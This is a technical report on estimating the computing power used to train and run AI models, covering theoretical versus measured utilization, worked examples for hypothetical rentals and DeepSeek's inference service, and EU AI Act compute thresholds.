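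Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts with the company's own disclosures that it used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI mainly rents NVIDIA chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched NVIDIA's sales mix, with a delay of up to two quarters for installation. If H100s made up 60% of the power capacity sold in a year and A100s made up 40%, 100 MW of new capacity would count as 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

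The assumed mix makes a large difference. Including the rest of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s:

1.9 GW of H100s: 1.9 × 10⁹ ÷ 1,450 ≈ 1.3 million H100 equivalents

1.9 GW of GB200s: 1.9 × 10⁹ ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 ≈ 2.3 million H100 equivalents

For a mix of chip generations, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range allows for rounding in OpenAI's figures and a 10% chance that those figures include cooling and other building equipment, which would leave less power for the chips.

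Estimating OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending gives a similar answer to the power estimate for the end of 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the annual rate of spending at the end of 2025 and divides it by the price of renting chips, which gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, where the spending estimate is 506,000 and the power estimate is 384,000.

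Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it relied on spending alone. It estimated an annual spending rate of $3.58 billion and a price of $1.95 per hour for each H100 equivalent:

3.58 × 10⁹ ÷ (1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 210,000 H100 equivalents

The main source for the end of 2025 is an investor memo from OpenAI, a competitor, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have grown faster late in the year or used cheaper chips, which could explain the difference. Epoch AI's result of over one million H100 equivalents is consistent with its separate estimate that Anthropic probably used Trainium chips equivalent to 500,000 to 700,000 H100s at two Amazon sites.

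Even what counts as a developer's compute is uncertain. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes this computation for Anthropic, which pays for it, but tries to exclude it for OpenAI, which did not. Including or excluding it can change an estimate by around 10–25%. For Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers also have to separate frontier AI from the parent company's other uses of its chips, such as recommending advertisements.

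An outside estimate has one advantage over a single provider's records. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so none of these companies can see its total from its own bills. Epoch AI's method covers the whole fleet, but only at the level of theoretical compute. At full 8-bit speed, the central estimate for OpenAI corresponds to:

1.74 × 10⁶ × 1,979 × 10¹² × 86,400 ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP per day

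At that rate, the fleet would perform 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold, in about 48 minutes. The estimate is not based on measured utilization and combines research, training and inference, so it cannot show how much of that computation went into any particular model.

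## Combining the two into one estimate for a training run

A compute provider that has both billing records and chip readings can use them together. Heim and colleagues expect both to inform one overall estimate of a workload's compute. The argument for combining them has four premises:

- Both estimates describe the same quantity.
- Their errors have different causes.
- The measurements cover enough of the hardware.
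- The provider can separate the workload from the customer's other work.

A hypothetical rental helps to test them. A customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, and trains in BF16. The ceiling is:

20,000 × 5,184,000 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The provider has counter readings for 70% of the nodes, where utilization averages 31%. For the other 30%, it has only billing records and assumes utilization is between 20% and 45%. It believes 85% of the computation belongs to one main training run and wants to know how much compute that run used.

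### Do both estimates describe the same quantity?

The theoretical ceiling is the most computation the chips could have done. The provider must multiply it by an assumed utilization before comparing it with the computation the counters recorded. Heim and colleagues call theoretical compute "a derivative of empirical compute", useful when measurements are not available.

Assumed and measured utilization also need to be defined the same way. Most published figures are MFU, which leaves out recomputation. A provider that applies such a figure to its unmeasured nodes will undercount their operations by a quarter if the developer recomputes every forward pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example of a larger gap, where an operator declares 10²⁵ FLOP but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation.

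The two figures must also cover the same hours, but published utilization often leaves out restarts and idle time. The premise holds if the assumed utilization includes every operation the chips performed and applies to the whole rental, as the 20–45% range in the example does.

### Do their errors have different causes?

A theoretical estimate goes wrong mainly because the provider misjudges the utilization. An empirical estimate has other weaknesses, such as missing readings and work on padding. But the two calculations share most of their inputs:

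Theoretical: N × L × H × assumed utilization

Empirical: N × L × H × measured utilization

Both estimates use the same number of chips, time and peak throughput, so comparing them only tests the utilization. If the provider had assumed 30% utilization before the counters showed 31%, the estimates would agree almost perfectly. But if the customer had trained in FP8 instead of BF16, both would be only half the true figure.

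For chips with good readings, the provider's earlier assumption about utilization adds almost nothing to the combined estimate, because the provider made it only when it had no readings. Theoretical compute is more useful for setting an upper limit and for estimating the work of chips without readings.

An architecture-based count is a better check on the shared inputs because it doesn't depend on the chips or the number format. Benchmark scores are another check, though a much rougher one. Epoch AI fits curves to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then uses the curves to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. An error in the provider's chip records would not affect this estimate, but an unusually efficient training method would.

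### Do the measurements cover enough of the hardware?

If c is the coverage, u the measured utilization and v the utilization assumed for the unmeasured chips, the average utilization is:

U = c × u + (1 − c) × v

In the example, the two ends of the assumed range give:

0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.20 ≈ 0.277

0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.45 ≈ 0.352

Multiplying by the ceiling gives a total of 2.8 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the customer. Without counters, the same assumption would have given 2.1 to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

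The provider can also calculate an upper limit by assuming that the unmeasured chips ran at 100% utilization. The table shows both results for different levels of coverage, with measured utilization fixed at 31%.

| Coverage | Likely total (10²⁵ FLOP) | Upper limit (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1–4.6 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 2.6–3.9 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 2.8–3.6 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 3.1–3.3 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

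The coverage needed depends on the question. The provider cannot rule out that the customer passed 10²⁶ FLOP from the ceiling alone, but it can with an upper limit of 5.3 × 10²⁵, provided the format was BF16. Because the ceiling is only just above 10²⁶, readings from as few as 4% of the nodes would have been enough to rule this out. To show that the customer's total passed 10²⁵, the provider needs readings from about a third of the nodes if it assumes that the rest did nothing.

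The provider also can't draw conclusions about the unmeasured nodes unless the measured ones are representative. In most large training runs, the chips wait for one another after every step, so chips in the same run tend to do similar amounts of work. If the unmeasured nodes belonged to the main run, 31% would be a good guess for them too, and the range of 20–45% would be wider than necessary. If they were running something else, their utilization could fall outside that range.

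The reason for the missing readings also matters. A random software fault is unrelated to how hard a node was working. But a customer who switched off monitoring on selected nodes may have been hiding something, so the provider should report the upper limit rather than estimate from the measured nodes.

Multiplying averages introduces a further error if utilization varied with the number of chips. Erben and colleagues point out that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, which makes it impractical to submit logs for every chip. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips, the average utilization and the total running time instead. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips at 40% utilization for 30 days, then 20,000 chips at 25% for another 30 days. The averages are 15,000 chips and 32.5%, and multiplying them gives a total that is 8% too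 high. The developer can avoid this error by weighting each utilization figure by its chip-hours.

### Can the provider separate the workload?

If 85% of the customer's computation belongs to the main training run, that run used 2.4 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The counters do not measure this percentage, so the provider has to infer it from network traffic and the customer's declarations.

The procedure Heim and colleagues outline for classifying workloads would help here. The provider first runs known workloads on its own hardware and records their patterns. It then asks customers with access to large clusters to declare what they are running, checks the declarations against the patterns, and investigates uncertain cases.

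Even an accurate record of which chips the run used may not give the right percentage, because a share of chip time is not the same as a share of operations. Suppose that the main run took 85% of the chip time on the measured nodes, and that the other 15% went to inference at a utilization of 10%. To produce an average of 31%, the main run must have had a utilization of:

(0.31 − 0.15 × 0.10) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.347

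The main run would then account for 95% of the operations, and a provider that used 85% would underestimate the run's compute by about a tenth. The provider can avoid this by assigning each chip and hour to a workload before adding up the readings.

This doesn't work when two workloads share a chip at the same time. Erben and colleagues note that current tools cannot measure utilization separately for each process on a GPU. They recommend using the peak throughput of the smallest number format involved, which may overestimate the total. They think such sharing is rare in frontier training.

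Dishonest declarations are a bigger problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer with its own data center who claims that 80% of its compute goes to inference and 20% to training, when all of it goes to one training run. If the customer in the example made the same claim and the provider believed it, the provider would attribute only 5.7 to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to training, and the model would appear to fall below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

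Physical measurements could expose some false claims. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current drawn by GPU hardware and trained a detector on idle periods and inference. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. However, an operator who secretly trained during the initial recording could make the detector miss later training. The study also tested only whether the detector could identify training, so a provider would still have to work out how many operations the training involved.

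If the provider cannot justify any percentage, it can still say that the main run used at most the customer's upper limit of 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Using measurements and a ceiling side by side

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to replace the assumed utilization with a measured one wherever possible and report the ceiling next to the result. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) does this for a family of models that Thomson Reuters built by further training existing open models. Using utilization measured separately for each training stage, it estimates 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times what a uniform 30% utilization would have given, and reports a ceiling of 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

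The two figures imply an average utilization of about 65%, well above the 13–43% of the 16-bit pretraining runs discussed earlier. If the measurements recorded how often the chips were busy rather than how much arithmetic they did, the estimate would be too high. The run would still be below the 10²⁵ threshold, because even the ceiling is less than a tenth of that.

If an estimate is above the ceiling, at least one input is wrong. The customer may have used more chips than the records show, or a faster number format than the provider assumed. An estimate below the ceiling is weaker evidence that the inputs are right, since a large error can fit in the gap between 31% and 100%.

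### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time from a baseline estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the main run. The baseline assumes 32.5% utilization on the unmeasured chips, which is the middle of the range.

| Input | Values | Main run (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | BF16 or FP8 | 2.7 or 5.5 |
| Utilization of the unmeasured chips | 20–45% | 2.4–3.1 |
| Share belonging to the main run | 75–95% | 2.4–3.1 |
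| Utilization of the measured chips | 29–33% | 2.6–2.9 |

The number format affects the estimate most. With 70% coverage, the remaining uncertainty about utilization matters no more than a ten-point error in the share that belongs to the main run. A two-point error in the counter readings, typical of tests on single matrix multiplications, matters even less.

The range of 2.4 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations includes only the uncertainty about the unmeasured chips. If all the inputs except the number format are at their lowest or highest values at once, the range widens to 2.0 to 3.6 × 10²⁵. Both ranges count all the operations the chips executed, including any recomputation. If the developer recomputed every forward pass and the applicable rule excludes recomputation, the first range falls to 1.8 to 2.3 × 10²⁵.

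In FP8, the ceiling would be 2.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The counters would still read 31%, but that would mean twice as many operations. With the same assumptions about the unmeasured chips, the main run would have used 4.8 to 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A careful provider would lower those assumptions to 10–30%, because FP8 training usually reaches a smaller share of its peak, and would get 4.3 to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The upper limit for the customer's total would rise to 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the provider could no longer rule out 10²⁶.

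Many runs mix formats. If the tensor cores spent half their active time on FP8 and half on BF16, the effective peak would be 1,484 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and the original range would rise by half, to 3.6–4.6 × 10²⁵.

Typical speeds can help the provider judge which format is more likely. At 31% utilization, each chip performs about 307 × 10¹² FLOP/s in BF16 or 613 × 10¹² in FP8. The BF16 speed is ordinary for a well-run training job, but the FP8 speed is two-thirds higher than the 368 × 10¹² that NVIDIA measured when training DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on the same type of chip. Pure FP8 training is therefore less likely, though still possible, because a dense model might run faster than DeepSeek-V3's mixture of experts.

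Epoch AI's confidence labels reflect the same difference between utilization and number format. It labels an estimate "confident" if it expects the true value to lie within a factor of three in 90% of cases. An estimate that assumes a utilization of 30–50% can still get that label. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, the developers did not report the number format or whether they used the tensor cores. Epoch AI says these missing details could change the result by a factor of four. That much uncertainty moves an estimate into the "likely" category, which allows a factor of ten.

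### When the estimates disagree

A disagreement can be more informative than a combined figure because it may have a cause that the provider can find. Suppose the developer in the example reports a model with 150 billion active parameters, trained on 22 trillion tokens:

6 × 1.5 × 10¹¹ × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The provider's estimate of 2.4 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations is 20–55% higher than the developer's. If the developer confirms that it recomputed every forward pass, the expected number of executed operations rises to 2.6 × 10²⁵, which is within the provider's range. The two estimates would then be consistent, and the developer's lower figure would be the right one for a rule that excludes recomputation. Averaging the two figures at the start would have hidden why they differed.

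The size of disagreement that warrants investigation depends on how much the two estimates normally differ. Erben and colleagues cite an earlier finding that hardware-based and architecture-based estimates differ by at most a factor of two. They suggest that regulators who compare the two treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer has broken the rules.

A tenfold difference may be a reasonable standard for accusing a developer, but it is too high for deciding when to ask questions. If the developer in the example declared 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth or a sixth of the provider's estimate, it would pass the test even though that figure places the model below the AI Act's threshold. Innocent errors can also be much smaller than a factor of ten. The formula error that Pedersen and colleagues traced in the job on 288 chips caused only a twofold difference.

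Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two estimates cannot reliably detect fraud if the developer supplies the inputs for both, because the developer can choose false figures that make the estimates agree. They suggest a regulator could make its own estimate, for example by inferring hours of hardware use from energy consumption. A cloud provider's records would be harder for the developer to manipulate.

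### Should the provider average the estimates?

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, and that regulators compare the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) with the legal threshold. They base the proposal on 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database. The two estimates in each pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

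This comparison pairs hardware-based estimates, which can be theoretical or empirical, with architecture-based counts, as in the two methods that Epoch AI described in 2022. The factor of 1.4 therefore does not measure how closely a provider's theoretical and empirical estimates would agree.

Across the 608 training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, the counters showed an average utilization of 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points. A provider that assumed 25% for every job would have been right on average, but its error for a single job would typically have been about a third of that average. Using Heim and colleagues' assumption of 34% would also have made the average estimate 36% too high.

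The two methods may also be less independent than the 23 pairs suggest. Developers calculate MFU from an architecture-based count, so multiplying the hardware's capacity by a reported MFU reproduces that count. Any pairs calculated this way would agree even if the count were wrong.

The geometric mean has an advantage over an ordinary average because errors in compute estimates tend to be multiplicative, such as a factor of two in the peak throughput. In a geometric mean, an estimate that is double the true value and one that is half of it cancel out. For estimates of 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 2 × 10²⁵, while the ordinary average is 2.5 × 10²⁵.

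Erben and colleagues say that the geometric mean reduces the average difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18:

√(a × 1.4a) ≈ 1.18a

But this only shows how far the mean is from the lower estimate, a. The mean of any two numbers lies between them, so it is always closer to each than they are to one another. It could still be far from the true value, which may lie outside the pair. Erben and colleagues nevertheless use the difference between the mean and a, rounded up, to justify letting developers leave techniques out of detailed tracking if those techniques together use less than 20% of the compute.

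The study is also inconsistent about which average to use. Its main text recommends the geometric mean, but its guidance for developers recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower estimate. For estimates of 0.75 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 0.98 × 10²⁵, so the choice of average would decide whether the model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold.

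A more basic objection is that averaging does not remove an error both estimates share. If two estimates each have a typical error of 30% and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 21%, but if the errors are perfectly correlated, the average is no better than either estimate. For example, if a provider uses the wrong number format in both its theoretical and its empirical estimate, averaging the two does not reduce the resulting error.

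Averaging can make a good estimate worse. Suppose the typical error is 5% for the counters and 33% for an assumed utilization. If the errors are unrelated, an equal average has a typical error of about 17%, more than three times that of the counters alone. The provider would do better to give the counters nearly all the weight, in effect replacing the assumption with the measurement.

It makes even less sense to average an estimate with an upper limit. In the example, the geometric mean of the ceiling and the middle estimate of the customer's total is:

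√(10.3 × 3.2) ≈ 5.7, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP

This is higher than 5.3 × 10²⁵, the most the customer could have done in BF16 given the counter readings. The ceiling only rules out higher values, so the provider should not average it with an estimate of the true value. Erben and colleagues' proposal has a milder form of the same problem. They describe hardware-based estimates as a natural ceiling check on architecture-based ones, because hardware-based estimates usually include all the computation. If so, the average of the two will be too high whenever the architecture-based count is correct.

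## Estimating the compute used for inference

The amount of hardware a customer rents is a less reliable guide to the compute used in inference than in training. Developers try to keep a training cluster busy throughout, but the load on a service that answers users' requests varies with demand, so the provider has to keep some chips in reserve. Even when there are plenty of requests, generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

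### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A language model first processes all the tokens of the prompt together (prefill). It then generates the answer one token at a time (decode), because each new token depends on the ones before it. Both stages need only the forward pass, so each token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, meaning a parameter that the model uses for that token. A model with 37 billion active parameters therefore uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

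The formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, adds a term for attention. For Hu's 8-billion-parameter model, attention would add about 17% to the operation count when the model generates a token after 5,000 others. After 100,000 tokens, attention would take 3.5 times as many operations as the rest of the model. The simple count is therefore too low for services that handle long documents.

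Reading a prompt and generating text take a similar number of operations per token but use the hardware very differently. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares reading the prompt to training, since the chip processes many tokens in parallel and is often limited by its arithmetic speed. Generating text is usually limited by memory speed, because the chip has to load the parameters from memory for every new token but performs only two operations with each parameter.

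DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports that its attention software reads memory at 3,000 GB per second on an H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If each parameter is one byte, a chip serving a single request at that speed performs roughly 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.3% of the H100's FP8 peak.

Operators therefore process many requests in a batch, so that the chip can use each parameter several times after loading it. In this example, it would take about 330 simultaneous requests to reach the peak. A mixture-of-experts model needs many more. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so each expert receives only one token in 32 on average, and the batch would need more than 10,000 requests.

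Batching has limits. The chip stores intermediate results for every token of a request in the KV cache and rereads them for each new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each request has its own cache, so memory speed limits attention during generation however large the batch is. Larger batches also need more memory and can slow responses, as *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) notes.

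The operator's choice of response speed can change utilization by a factor of ten. In SemiAnalysis' benchmark comparison *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100*, an H100 handled 266 tokens per second when each user received 42 tokens per second, but only 23 when each user received 100. Each token took about the same number of operations, so utilization fell by a factor of almost 12.

Newer chips complicate the comparison further. At 42 tokens per second per user, a B200 handled 18 times as many tokens as an H100. Epoch AI counts the closely related GB200 as only 2.53 H100s, based on peak throughput. Differences in software and in how the chips were connected probably explain some of the gap, but a provider that compared a B200 with an H100 by peak throughput alone would badly misjudge how much text they can produce.

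### Fluctuating demand and spare capacity

Requests arrive unevenly and users expect quick answers, so operators provide enough chips for busy periods, which leaves some capacity idle at other times. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent used this idle time on 8,054 chips. The system runs less urgent inference when the main service is idle and pauses it within a millisecond when new requests arrive.

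The added work ran 34.6% of the time on average, and 2,170 dedicated chips would have done the same amount. Theoretical compute for the 8,054 chips would have been the same without it.

Many services process prompts and generate answers on separate groups of chips. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the slower group limits how many requests the service can handle. If users start sending short questions that need long answers, the chips that process prompts may be mostly idle while the others are fully used.

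Gaps in measurements are harder to fill when chips are unevenly active, because readings from one chip can be a poor guide to another chip running the same workload. Chips in the same training run tend to be equally busy, but in Tencent's records, 32% of the services that used several chips had chips whose activity overlapped only partly.

Power readings need a correction for idle time too. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activity of 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. It looked for periods of at least five seconds in which a program was loaded but the GPU did almost nothing. An L40S GPU drew about 110 watts in this state, compared with 35 watts when no program was loaded. A provider that subtracted only the 35 watts would wrongly count the other 75 or so as power used for computation.

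Such periods accounted for 48% of the energy used by the university's long-running inference services, but only 6% of the energy used for training. The team also replayed industry request patterns on L40S chips, and the share ranged from 7% to 65%. These replays used one model and a fixed number of chips, so they show how much the share can vary, not what is typical of large companies.

Published figures for inference "utilization" often measure something other than arithmetic. Tencent's 34.6% is a share of time. *Harvest* (2026) cites an average of 43% for a cloud provider's inference cluster, which is the share of memory in use. Neither figure can serve as U in the formula for theoretical compute.

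### DeepSeek's service over 24 hours

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) contains enough information to calculate both a hardware ceiling and an architecture-based count for a real service. It covers 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Chinese time. The company served V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, from an average of 226.75 nodes with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips. Most of the matrix multiplications used FP8. If the H800 has the same FP8 peak as the H100, the ceiling is:

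1,814 × 86,400 × 1,979 × 10¹² ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Over the same period, the service received 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. For 342 billion of the input tokens, it reused results already stored on disk, which is possible when a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one. It therefore had to process only 266 billion input tokens. The models use 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters for each token, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), so the count is:

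2 × 37 × 10⁹ × (266 + 168) × 10⁹ ≈ 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 10% of the ceiling. The count leaves out attention, and the average output token had 4,989 earlier tokens in its cache, so the true share was higher. Even if attention doubled the number of operations, the share would be only about 21%.

The next table compares the count with other estimates that someone might make from the same information.

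| Method | FLOP in 24 hours | Compared with the token count |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 ceiling, average number of nodes | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9.7 times |
| FP8 ceiling, peak of 278 nodes all day | 3.8 × 10²³ | 11.8 times |
| 34% of the BF16 peak, average number of nodes | 5.3 × 10²² | 1.6 times |
| Token count, including cached input | 5.7 × 10²² | 1.8 times |
| Token count, excluding cached input | 3.2 × 10²² | 1 |

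It is easy to count cached tokens by mistake because DeepSeek charges for them, though at a lower price. Someone who knew only the total number of tokens billed would overestimate the computation by 79%.

DeepSeek also reports that nodes reading prompts averaged about 73,700 input tokens per second each, including cached tokens, while nodes generating answers averaged about 14,800 output tokens per second each. At these speeds, the day's work would require 95.5 nodes for reading and 131.4 for generating. The total, 226.9, is almost exactly the average number of nodes in use, so the speeds appear to include any time the nodes spent waiting.

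The same 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token converts the speeds into utilization. For comparison, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 12 nodes of H100s with prompts of 2,000 tokens. Each node processed 52,300 input tokens per second or generated 22,300 output tokens per second.

| Share of the FP8 peak, excluding attention | Reading prompts | Generating answers |
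|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service | 15% | 7% |
| LMSYS's test | 24% | 10% |

The LMSYS figures depend on the assumption that the test did not reuse stored results. Chips in this performance test also reached only 10% utilization while generating, so idle time was probably not the main reason for DeepSeek's low utilization. But the chips, software and requests differed from DeepSeek's, so the comparison can't show how much of DeepSeek's capacity was idle.

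These figures describe one day at one company in early 2025. A provider could use 10% of the FP8 peak as a first guess for a similar service, but the benchmark results for different response speeds suggest that it could easily be off by a factor of several. The token count is far more reliable if the provider can get it. A company that sells model access by the token has the necessary records, but one that only rents out chips would have to ask its customer for them.

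### Which quantity to measure

Total training compute is a proxy for a model's capability, but running a model does not make it more capable in the same way. Total inference compute also keeps growing for as long as the service exists. At the rate calculated above, DeepSeek's service would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 311 days, even if its models and number of users never changed.

Heim and colleagues are interested in inference compute because it is related to how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work. If a model is capable enough to cause harm, running more or faster copies may increase the risk and justify closer oversight. The rate of computation is therefore more informative than the total, but it can't distinguish many slow copies from a few fast ones.

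A "copy" is also hard to define. DeepSeek used 18 nodes for each unit that generated answers, so an average of 131.4 nodes corresponds to about seven units. But each unit served many users at once. The service generated 1.9 million tokens per second, and each answer arrived at 20–22 tokens per second, so it was generating roughly 90,000 answers at any moment. For someone worried about thousands of AI agents working in parallel, the number of simultaneous answers is more relevant than the number of units.

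Token counts measure output more directly than operation counts do. A model with ten times as many active parameters needs about ten times as many operations to write the same text, but it does not necessarily do ten times as much work for its users. However, a token from a weak model is not equivalent to one from a strong model, so token counts are most useful for tracking a single model over time. They should also include the hidden tokens that reasoning models generate before they answer.

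A provider that has only hardware data can report the average and peak rate of computation, with a range for utilization. To estimate how many copies of the model are running, it also needs the model's size, the number of tokens generated and the speed of each answer, which normally come from whoever runs the model.

### Training runs that contain inference

Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning because the model has to generate many answers before it can learn from them. Liu and colleagues note that this inference typically arrives in large periodic batches, so the load on the chips varies much more than in pretraining.

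One average utilization taken from pretraining can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose a model generates answers at 7% of the FP8 peak, as in DeepSeek's service, and trains at 19%, the speed NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s. If the developer trains on every generated token, which takes six operations per active parameter on top of the two for generating it, the average utilization is:

(2 + 6) ÷ (2/0.07 + 6/0.19) ≈ 13%

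Developers often generate more answers than they use. The table shows how these extra answers change the compute estimate. It excludes the time spent on prompts, scoring and waiting.

| Share of generated tokens used for training | Generation's share of operations | Generation's share of chip time | Average utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 48% | 13% |
| 50% | 40% | 64% | 11% |
| 10% | 77% | 90% | 8% |

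A provider that assumed 19% throughout would overestimate the computation by 43% in the first case and by a factor of 2.3 in the last. The actual percentages depend on the model and software. A developer that doesn't need quick answers can also use larger batches to raise utilization during generation. The provider can avoid much of the error by estimating generation and training separately, if the two workloads run on different chips or at different times.

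This matters more as reinforcement learning grows. Epoch AI and its coauthors from Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that compute for training reasoning models had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. They estimated that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental DeepSeek model, took about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model. In a project like Beam, where reinforcement learning took more chip time than pretraining, an error in the reinforcement learning estimate could outweigh any error in the pretraining estimate.

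The inference that generates synthetic data may run on another company's chips. For example, the developers of phi-4 used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to produce training material. To the company whose chips ran GPT-4o, this would have looked much like any other inference.

### Tracking how developers divide their compute

Readers can also infer little about a developer's priorities from its total compute without a breakdown by purpose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes that AI companies track the FLOP they use for each stage of training, evaluations, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference includes the coding and research agents that a company's own staff use.

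Chan and colleagues want to find out how far AI systems are taking over AI research. If an AI company's internal inference grows faster than its inference for customers, the company may be automating more of its research. If both grow at the same rate, the company may simply be getting bigger. They caution that more efficient models or a change in the market could also change the ratio between the two.

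They expect large developers to have most of the data already, because these companies track compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure. Sorting the data into categories is harder. They suggest using one automated classifier to label the jobs submitted to a cluster and another to label records of conversations and agents' work. Companies might still categorize the same work differently. For example, one could record the answers generated during reinforcement learning as training and another as internal inference.

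A breakdown of compute in chip-hours can also understate training compared with the breakdown in FLOP that Chan and colleagues propose. At night, when demand was low, DeepSeek moved some of its inference nodes to research and training. If it had kept all 278 nodes busy for the whole 24 hours, 18% of the node time would have gone to this other work. If that work had all been training at the speed NVIDIA measured on H100s, it would have accounted for 29% of the operations.

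An independent provider would struggle to produce this breakdown itself, because a model performs the same operations for an employee as for a customer. Outsiders can make rough estimates from spending. Epoch AI starts from a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from selling access to its models. It infers that these sales brought in roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Because most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, Epoch AI estimates that serving customers who bought through the cloud partners took only about 10% of its total compute.

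Such estimates cannot separate the compute used by internal agents from the compute used for experiments, and companies have reasons to keep the details secret. Chan and colleagues rate the information as highly sensitive because it shows how a company's resources and research productivity compare with its competitors'. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially and possibly publish only industry-wide totals.

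## How laws and regulators use these estimates

Some rules apply to the computation that went into a model. Regulators need an estimate of operations to apply them, which can be theoretical, empirical or architecture-based. Other rules apply to the computing power available to a company, whether or not it is used, and these require only the number of chips and their peak throughput. To check a developer's declared figure, regulators need evidence that the developer doesn't control.

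### Thresholds for training compute

The EU uses two thresholds. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose AI models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. It applies to models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", which is not the same as a compute provider.)

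The type of estimate can determine which side of a threshold a model falls on, as Ciarfaglia and colleagues' Italian model shows. Using measured utilization, they estimated its training compute at 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, below both thresholds. The hardware ceiling for the same training was about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. An estimate that assumed 30% utilization would have fallen below that threshold, while one that assumed 40% would have exceeded it.

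The 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. Erben and colleagues cite this power in response to the criticism that small models increasingly outperform larger ones. They accept the criticism that neither 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US executive order has a clear scientific justification.

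They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one also captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A regulator that wanted to track a fixed level of capability would have to lower the threshold over time, because developers keep finding ways to achieve the same results with less computation. The Act allows the Commission to update the threshold, but only through a separate legal act. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10²⁵ FLOP.

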